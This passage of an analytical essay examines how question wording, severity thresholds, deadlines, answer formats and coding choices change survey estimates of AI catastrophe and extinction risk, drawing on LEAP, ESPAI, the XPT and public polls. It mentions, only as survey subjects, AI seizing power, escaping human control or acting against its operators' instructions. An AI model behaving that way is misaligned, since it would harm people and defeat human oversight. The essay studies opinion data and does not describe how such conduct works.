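| More than 10% of people die | Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A reporter could write that experts see a 62% chance of an AI disaster by 2050, or a 1% chance, and cite the same panel in the same round for both. Most of the difference comes from the severity of the event. The 1% is for an event that kills ten per cent of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. The 62% is for one with a threshold of 50 deaths, which a bad train crash can reach, and its definition can also be met without any deaths. Forecasters mostly expected the smaller event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, so the 62% is weak evidence of how many of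 them expect machines to seize power.

Experts gave the smaller event a 50% chance of happening by 2035, assuming it happens by 2050. Since they put the chance of it happening by 2050 at 62%, the overall chance that it happens by 2035 is about 31% (0.62 × 0.50). This figure is rough because multiplying two medians does not give an exact median.

The figures for the larger catastrophe depend on how fast AI develops by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher if progress is rapid. That is correct for catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100, but the risk by 2030 is more than twelve times higher (1 ÷ 0.08).

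Neither row gives the overall risk, which also depends on how probable each scenario is. Suppose, for simplicity, that these are the only two. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%:

(0.20 × 10%) + (0.80 × 2%) = 3.6%

Someone who gives rapid progress an 80% chance would put the probability of catastrophe at 8.4%. The two people differ only in how likely they think rapid progress is, since they agree on how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

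The fivefold difference also does not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four fifths. A world with rapid progress may differ from one with slow progress in other ways, such as weaker regulation, and forecasters may have taken those differences into account. The Institute says only that the scenarios partially identify the added risk.

A survey question must also define what counts as caused by AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance that by 2100 a catastrophe from any cause will kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period, and a 10% chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the remaining dangers as substantial risks of their own. Forecasters might disagree about whether to count an engineered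 pandemic as caused by AI if its makers had used a chatbot for advice.

LEAP and ESPAI are hard to compare even when their numbers are similar, because their questions count different outcomes. Only ESPAI's question counts a future in which AI permanently takes power without killing anyone, and only LEAP's counts a war that kills a billion people but leaves the survivors free.

### Other catastrophes, other conditions

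Other research defines "catastrophe" to include milder events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk that AI poses over the next five years. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

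Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that "could kill millions". The study it covered also counted economic damage, so an expert who expected a $150 billion cyberattack with no casualties would have helped to raise its figures too. LEAP's experts gave at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, but LEAP's definition required hundreds of times as many deaths as this study's threshold of one million.

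The same experts also judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if the world carries on as usual. Assuming practical safety measures are in place, they put only five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. A journalist who leaves out the condition could therefore report either 18 or five risks above 10%.

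A condition can also raise estimates. For an audience at Harvard University, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted ESPAI's general question by adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. People who expect governments or companies to intervene in time would have reason to give a higher number to that version. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in ESPAI.

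The difference in results cannot be attributed entirely to the extra word. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, they picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the earlier survey. The paper lists these differences, but its data cannot show how much each one contributed.

### What a complete question must specify

ESPAI's general question names an event and a cause, but no deadline, and it leaves respondents to decide what disempowerment means. To make answers comparable, a question has to specify:

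- The event, with a threshold that an observer could check, such as a number of deaths within a given period. For disempowerment, the question would have to describe what people could no longer do.
- The cause, including whether AI must bring about the harm directly or only contribute to it.
- The deadline, as a calendar date. "Within 100 years" means 2123 in a survey from 2023 and 2126 in one from 2026.
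- The condition, or a statement that there is none. If there is one, respondents should also say how probable they think it is, so that researchers can work out the overall risk.

A question that meets these requirements might read: "Whatever the pace of AI progress, what is the probability that AI systems acting against their operators' instructions will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within any five-year period ending before 2051?" It is long, and respondents could still disagree about "directly". It also leaves out deliberate misuse and futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so a survey meant to cover those needs separate questions.

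## How the answer format changes a probability

People can give very different probabilities for the same event, deadline and condition if researchers change the answer format. The most extreme case comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT, its 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters. The Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity will go extinct by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%.

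The Institute then resurveyed people from the same sample using a different form. The form first listed ten events of known probability, such as a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

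The new answer, 1 in 15 million, was smaller than 5% (1 in 20) by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters, percentage | Experts, percentage | Public, percentage | Public, "1 in X" with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
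| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The last column makes it hard to believe that the public's percentages are about right, even though both lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts. That column also matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because in a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270.

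AI's share of the total risk changed much less. It was 40% when respondents answered in percentages (2 ÷ 5) and 50% when they answered in odds (15 ÷ 30). Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, but respondents may have had a steadier idea of how the risks compare than of how large each one is.

### The examples and the odds

The Institute changed both the answer format (percentages or odds) and the examples, so these results can't show how much each contributed to the difference. Asking people a second time, just after showing them a list of rare events, may also have hinted that their first answer was too high.

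Some evidence suggests that the examples had a large effect. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, described a follow-up in which the researchers removed the rarest events from the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest probability left. Karger thought they might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might only have meant that the risk is very low. Either way, a different list would probably have produced a median other than 1 in 15 million.

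The format may also matter on its own. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than the equivalent "5%". Someone who wants to express a given level of worry might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. This fits the direction of the result but seems unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000.

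The same guide recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures that have different denominators. The Institute asked respondents to compare such figures in its list.

Separating the two changes would take four randomly chosen groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group in each pair would see examples. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed a similar test. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five. If the first group still gave tiny answers, the examples would be the main cause.

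### Do percentages inflate small risks?

Some people suspect that asking for percentages inflates estimates of small risks, for two reasons. The first is that respondents may round to whole numbers, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers are in view. In daily life, percentages mostly describe fairly likely events, such as rain or an election win, while odds of one in a million remind people of lotteries.

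Karger suspects that many people who give a low percentage do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and, in his paraphrase, put it at "Maybe like 15%".

Asking about a rare event can have a similar effect. People usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked to think about them, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris with the Institute, 2023). If so, any survey about extinction will tend to inflate the risk, whatever its answer format.

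AI Impacts has replied to this concern because its own survey, ESPAI, asks for percentages and has a median of 5%. It makes four points:

- A researcher who believes the probability is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Rounding does not lead to 5%.
- Many respondents gave much higher answers. If 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean.
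- People who had given a lot of thought to the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had not. If comparison with other rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, one would expect the opposite.
- Only one study is known to have found the effect, and its low answers may be no more reliable than the usual ones.

The reply deals well with rounding. AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions, but those answers are already below the median, so correcting them would leave it at 5%. Nearly half of those who saw the general version said 10% or more, so the median would probably still be a few per cent even if everyone who answered from 5% up to just below 10% had meant something tiny.

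Anchoring is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require people to have a tiny number in mind. They may have no number until they are asked for one. The XPT's public sample also had a median of 5%, and it fell to 1 in 15 million. Medians don't show how individuals moved, but it is very unlikely that everyone who had said 5% or more kept to that answer.

The point about people who had thought a lot about AI is also weaker than it looks. Some of them may have thought about it because they were worried, and thinking about AI is different from comparing its risks with the risk of being struck by lightning.

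AI researchers are probably less sensitive to the format than the public, since they work with probabilities and many already have views. But the effect is so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If a new format lowered the XPT experts' 3% by a factor of only 1,000, it would become 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000.

### Which format is more accurate?

Nobody knows which format gives better estimates of extinction risk, and researchers cannot check survey answers against the outcome. They can, however, test the formats on rare events whose frequency they know to see which produces the most accurate estimates.

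Karger tried this informally on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure raised her estimate and made it far more accurate, so reference events do not always push estimates down.

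Karger said he didn't know whether examples help on average. By September 2024, a larger experiment led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov had collected answers from a few hundred people. Some ways of asking about low probabilities were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger didn't say which, and he was unsure whether the difference would last. The Institute had not yet tried the reference events on experts or superforecasters. In late 2025, one of its researchers said that LEAP, its current panel, includes tests of question format.

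Even an answer format that clearly worked best for questions about bee stings might not be the best one for questions about AI, because past deaths provide a base rate for fatal stings and there is none for human extinction.

### Asking for a date or for a probability

Format also affects forecasts of when something will happen. ESPAI asked half its respondents in how many years an event would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened (the fixed-probability format). It asked the other half how likely the event was to have happened within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 (the fixed-years format).

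In both formats, respondents give points on the same curve, which shows how the probability that an event has happened rises over time. To be consistent, a person who expects a 50% chance within 15 years must give at least 50% for 20 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, calls the formats logically equivalent apart from the points they sample. But answers differed between formats on every forecasting question in that survey and in pilot studies.

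Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, the fixed-probability group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, in 2040, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away, in 2057. The well-known forecast of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight because the researchers do not know which format is more accurate. A different weighting would have produced a different forecast.

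To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. A gamma distribution always rises toward 100% eventually, but Ruth gives only a 40% chance that such machines will ever exist. In the fixed-probability format, she has no year to give for 50%. In the fixed-years format, she can answer 5%, 10% and 30%, but her fitted curve will still pass 50% at some later date. She is then counted as expecting the machines late, although she thinks they will probably never exist.

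This may explain part of the gap between the formats, depending on how many people think like Ruth and what they enter when they have no honest answer. Anchoring may also contribute, since a form that mentions 50 years could make distant dates seem more natural.

Describing the event differently has changed ESPAI's dates even more. Respondents asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every *task*. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain this gap either. The questions also differed in two other ways. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

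Some evidence favours fixing the probabilities and asking people for the values. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, people divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the other, they gave the values that matched five fixed probabilities, from 5% to 95%. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and their accuracy in the fifth was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges.

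The fixed-probability format is better at identifying people who forecast consistently well. This does not mean that their forecasts are more accurate in that format. None of the examples concerned the arrival of AI. The study also scored the two formats by different rules, which could account for some of the difference. Some people found fixed probabilities confusing and gave values that went down where they should have gone up.

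*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also split its respondents between fixed-date and fixed-probability questions. Until researchers know which format is better, using both at least shows how much the answers depend on it.

### A share of votes is not a probability

A percentage can also stand for something other than a probability. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress.

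Elections show the difference. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

Suppose, for simplicity, that progress can only be rapid or slow. Omar, an invented panelist, gives rapid progress a 30% chance. He trusts his colleagues, and expects 90% of them to recognise whichever outcome occurs. If progress is rapid, 90% will vote "rapid", and if it is slow, 10% will do so by mistake. On average, he expects this share to vote "rapid":

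(0.30 × 90%) + (0.70 × 10%) = 34%

Lena gives rapid progress only a 10% chance, but she expects just 70% of the panel to judge correctly:

(0.10 × 70%) + (0.90 × 30%) = 34%

Omar thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Lena does, but they give the same answer, so readers can't work out either person's probability from the 34% alone.

Omar might not answer 34% anyway. The Institute scored answers by squared error, which makes the average the best answer, but few people would calculate it in the middle of a long survey. He might instead give the share he thinks most likely, 10%, or misread the question and give his own probability, 30%.

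Critics who raised the problem online argued that many panelists had probably misread the question. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread it. The Institute's own report had described the question in two different ways, both incorrect. If most panelists did give their own probabilities, the original summary may have been close to what they meant, but there is no way to tell.

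The Institute's researchers asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A vote has a definite result, so the Institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Asking about the whole panel also reduces the influence of any member who would call progress rapid whatever happened. Karger also argued that the problem did not greatly affect the report's results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. The critics noted that the problem concerned only one of 18 questions.

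Asking people to predict what others will say also has experimental support. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a study that divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group gave forecasts unpaid, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid group.

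That study supports the method, but not the way the Institute reported the LEAP result. A good guess at the superforecasters' probability is itself a probability, but LEAP asked for a share of votes after the event, which is a different quantity.

By early December 2025, the Institute had corrected the report. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that rapid progress is the closest match. The number is the same, but the report no longer presents it as the chance of rapid progress. One critic suggested that future surveys ask panelists for both their own probability, which shows what they believe, and a prediction about the panel, which the Institute can score.

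### How slow is "slow"?

A separate complaint was that even LEAP's slowest scenario assumed a lot of progress. There was no option for less. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can also write a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional human help.

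The critic thought most experts would have called this scenario unlikely if they had seen it on its own. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, the median forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Labelling so much progress "slow" could also act as an anchor, making the moderate and rapid scenarios seem more ordinary.

A LEAP researcher replied that panelists only had to choose the *best* match, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose "slow". The scenarios also described what AI would be able to do, not how widely people would use it. Some panelists had the opposite objection, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. By December 2026, AI models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so that part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious.

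The reply clarifies where people who expect little progress should put their answer, but it doesn't show whether the labels affected other people's answers. The Institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves. Without that scenario, the 28% for "slow" combines people who expect a capable assistant with people who expect almost no change. The same caution applies to LEAP's later estimates of catastrophe under slow progress.

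## Unprompted worries, priorities and agreement with statements

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will cause human extinction. If a pollster asks what worries her most about AI, she says jobs. If he asks which two problems the government should tackle first, she picks rent and health care. But if he reads out a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, she agrees, because 2% seems far too high to her. She counts as worried about extinction only on the last question.

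Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both (27 − 25). These answers don't show that voters "don't care", as the title says, because someone who may name only two issues can still care a great deal about a third.

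An issue's rank also depends on the length of the list. In *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by the American polling firm Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance. In the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), it ranked 30th of 40. Because the second list was one issue longer, the lower rank doesn't show that people cared less about AI. In both, AI was the issue gaining importance fastest.

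### Sorting researchers' worries

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3% named existential risk. They see this result as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative dangers receive.

One researcher sorted a tenth of the 3,718 written answers into 65 categories, or codes. After discussing and revising these, the team settled on 51 codes, including one for answers that did not address the question. It then coded every answer by hand, giving some two or three codes. The published percentages for the codes add up to about 137%, so the average answer had roughly 1.4 codes. The table shows the four most common codes and five that concern advanced or unsafe AI.

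| Code | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI under control and in line with human values |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
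| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

An answer about AI escaping human control could reasonably go under "existential risk", "alignment and control" or both. Merging these two codes would have given a share between 4.0% (if every "existential risk" answer also had the other code) and 7.4% (if none did). Merging the last five codes in the table could give a share as high as 12.0%, which is above the share for "malicious use".

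The true figure for all five codes would be lower than 12.0% because some answers had more than one of them. O'Donovan and colleagues did merge four codes about how people use AI: malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The percentages for these four add up to 26.8%, but only "nearly 25%" of answers had at least one of them. A similar overlap would reduce the 12.0% to about 11%.

The merged figure would not measure fear of extinction any better, though. It would include people who worry that automation will leave life without meaning, and one person who answered "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). If the codes about advanced AI are merged, the codes about use should be merged too, which would put use far ahead at almost 25%.

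In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main coder, Karanam, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the codes. She adds that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. The paper does not report how often a second coder would have chosen the same codes, a common check in this kind of work.

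### Why 3% does not contradict 5%

UCL's 3% is a share of people, while ESPAI's median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment is a probability. Suppose 100 researchers all put the probability of extinction at 5% but worry most about something that is already happening, such as fake videos. ESPAI's median would be 5% and UCL's share 0%. If instead three of them put the probability at 90% and worried most about extinction, while the other 97 put it at zero, ESPAI's median would be 0% and UCL's share 3%.

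More researchers may share a concern than mention it in answer to UCL's open-ended question. Only 7.1% of answers were about jobs, but the other researchers may also worry about unemployment. When the same researchers could tick harms on a list, the use of data without consent was among their top three, but only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data in their own words.

The subtitle of Karanam's article, "Our survey suggests not", is therefore too firm an answer. The survey does show that in 2024 few AI researchers had extinction at the front of their minds, and that no single worry dominated.

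O'Donovan and colleagues also criticize ESPAI for asking for probabilities, which they argue treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. An open question avoids this problem, but it can't show whether someone who wrote about fake news thinks the probability of extinction is zero or 20%.

Allowing only one worry per person also keeps shares low. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude interview 80,508 of its users. Each interview could count towards several worries, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. AI Scroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* reports that existential risk came up in 6.7% of the interviews, and jobs and the economy in 22.3%.

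Much larger shares of people report worries when they respond to a list. Anthropic (2026) showed 20 possible harms to 51,993 Americans, and 64% were worried about job loss. For each harm on the list, including AI "going rogue", at least a quarter of respondents had some worry. These respondents were members of the public, whereas the interviewees were Claude users, so the list may not explain the whole difference.

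The same survey asked people to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases. Respondents could choose only three hopes but as many fears as they liked, so the results don't show that more Americans fear for jobs than hope for cures. Anthropic warns that the two sets of figures are not comparable.

Codes with similar names can cover different things. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, and 57% rated AI's risks to society as high. Of this group, 17% gave people's ability to control AI as their main reason for that rating. That is about 10% of all adults (0.17 × 57), compared with 4.0% for "alignment and control" in UCL's study. But Pew's sample answer for this reason is about governments being too slow to regulate AI, and UCL had a separate code for regulation.

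### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

Several polls have asked the public what could cause human extinction. The share who choose AI depends heavily on whether the pollster mentions AI first.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, asked 300 Americans a similar question, and 24% mentioned AI. The other polls in the table mentioned AI in the question or the answer options.

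| Source | Respondents | Task | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 1,452 British adults, 2024 | List three likely causes of extinction | 9% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 300 American adults, latest of four surveys | List three possible causes of extinction | 24% |
| YouGov, cited by Rethink Priorities | British adults, 2023 | Pick up to three causes from a list | 17% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2,444 American adults, April 2023 | Pick the likeliest cause from a list | 4% |
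| YouGov | 1,000 American citizens, April 2023 | Say how concerned they are that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |

In Britain, 17% picked AI from YouGov's list and 9% named it unprompted in the open survey. The effect of the prompt may be even larger than this gap, because nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents picked about two on average. More answers per person should have raised the share for AI, as they apparently did for climate change, which rose from 38% to 58%. Perhaps people find AI a plausible cause of extinction only once someone suggests it. Rethink Priorities also considers that they may think of it but fear looking silly.

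The 24% figure is less reliable. Even a random sample of 300 people would have a margin of error of about 5 points, and these 300 came from Prolific, an opt-in site. The Observatory itself calls the method rough and says that the 24% is not very meaningful by itself. Its April 2024 survey found 15%, so the date may explain part of the gap with the British result.

The Observatory uses this question to measure awareness, so people who leave AI out count as unaware of the risk. Ruth would list nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change, and would therefore count as unaware even though she has given the AI risk a probability.

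### How YouGov asked twice

The 46% in the table first appeared in a poll of 20,810 American adults in April 2023. YouGov asked how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race"; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Respondents had just read a question that quoted fears of AI's "profound risks to society and humanity".

After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll later that month and made several changes:

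- It moved the question with the quotation to after the extinction questions, and dropped an earlier one about AI overtaking human intelligence.
- It began with the end of humanity from any cause, asking how likely this was over various periods and how concerned people were.
- It let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did, and did not ask them about their concern.
- It asked about eight other causes as well, such as nuclear weapons and asteroids.

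The result was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, so the earlier questions had evidently not created the concern. But YouGov changed several things at once, and some effects may have offset each other. Leaving out people who thought the event impossible should have lowered the figure, and mentioning specific causes seems to have raised it. When YouGov asked about extinction from any cause, 43% were concerned, fewer than for AI or for nuclear weapons (66%).

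"Concerned" should be interpreted cautiously, since a quarter of respondents in the same poll were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. Rethink Priorities points out that people may call themselves concerned because they think an event is likely, because it would be terrible, or because they feel anxious about it. When it asked Americans how much they worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, 72% said only a little or not at all.

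### Agreeing with a statement

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities showed it to Americans, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, only 4% had picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The two results are compatible because a person can want governments to deal with many risks but can name only one as the most likely.

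Some of the 59% may also reflect agreement bias. People may agree with almost any statement to be polite, to finish sooner, or because they have no opinion and the statement sounds reasonable. They may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect.

Researchers can test for this bias by showing a random half of the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 59% of one half agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 50% of the other half agreed that it should not. Since random halves should hold the same views, at least 9% of people would apparently agree with whichever statement they were shown (59 + 50 − 100). O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of AI researchers agreed that AGI "is inevitable", but they did not define AGI or try the opposite statement.

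People who disagree with a statement may be rejecting only part of it. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, and 31% disagreed with the statement. Of these, 36% said that other priorities mattered more, 23% that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% that it was not yet a threat. So only about 7% of the whole sample (0.31 × 23%) disagreed on the grounds that AI would not cause extinction.

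### Three ways to ask about a pause

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. YouGov's first poll described the letter and the fears expressed in it before asking about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the second poll, YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions: the original, one without any arguments, and one that added critics' arguments. Rethink Priorities wrote its own balanced version, which mentioned only "some" technology leaders in favour and others against.

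| Poll and version | Support | Oppose | Support, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll, letter and its fears | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, second poll, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, second poll, letter and its fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, second poll, both sides | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, both sides | 51% | 25% | 67% |

Rethink Priorities gives the lowest of YouGov's three results as 58%, but YouGov's article gives 57%. Either way, the one-sided introduction made little difference. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is over 7 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

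The original wording drew 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second, a gap too large to be mostly chance. The first poll came very soon after the letter, and its questions were in a different order. Timing and context may have mattered more here than the arguments in the question.

### The Blue Rose dispute

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans which of two priorities was more important for the government in managing AI. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits the profits of American technology companies. The other was to help these companies innovate and outcompete the world, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Of the respondents, 58% chose helping workers, 20% chose helping companies, and 22% were not sure.

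*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls this a false choice. ITIF is a think tank that wants faster productivity growth and accepts that this eliminates some jobs. It argues that technology raises living standards over time, so workers and companies need not be opponents. Blue Rose Research does not appear to have published a reply, but its presentation includes the exact questions, so readers can check ITIF's main criticisms.

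The criticism of the choice itself is sound, because each option combines a policy with a drawback and someone who wants both innovation and help for workers has no good answer. The 58% therefore does not measure how many people would accept limits on profits, as opposed to simply wanting help for workers. But the wording does not seem to have created the desire for help. Another question in the same survey let respondents say that the government should not intervene to protect people from AI job losses, and only 15% did.

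ITIF also accuses the pollster of priming respondents with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite". The presentation does use such language, but the question about a rigged system came from a separate survey in December 2025. Respondents in March would not have seen it just before the AI questions unless Blue Rose repeated it without reporting the result.

ITIF criticizes the presentation for selective reporting, but its own reporting is also selective. It says that the presentation leads with the 69% who think AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful, and buries an even split on AI's future development, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Both results are on the same slide, under the headline that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF does not mention another result on that slide, that 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society.

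The last part of the presentation covers how much campaign videos raise support for Democrats. One script claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. Tests of the video measure how well it persuades people, not what they already think. The presentation's partisan purpose is a good reason to examine its other questions closely, but it does not make the answers wrong.

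*Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, later cited the 58% figure as the share of voters who "agree" that helping displaced workers should be the top priority. It does not mention that respondents were choosing between this option and only one alternative.

### When wording matters

Wording seems to matter little when every version asks about the same simple proposal, with the same answer options, and only the supporting arguments change, as in YouGov's pause experiment. Wording matters much more when it changes what people have to do, such as naming a risk instead of rating one, or when it adds a drawback or describes AI differently.

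The way a question describes AI may affect the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without this description a few months later, and 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's wording made people imagine hostile machines.

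But results can differ between polls even when the wording is nearly identical. The same two organisations asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was 55% in Monmouth's poll and 70% in the later one. Wording can hardly explain that 15-point difference, so it may not explain all of the 39-point gap on good and harm. Isolating the effect of wording requires randomly assigning respondents within one poll to different versions of the question, as YouGov did.

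For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults. Most of the comments on AI in war were negative, but when people heard that the US military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, more of them supported this than opposed it. The firm attributes the shift to moving from an abstract question to a specific one. However, each question's introduction may have pushed people towards the answer they gave. The "abstract" question began with Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the specific one stressed how fast AI had made the work.

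### Which messages make people act

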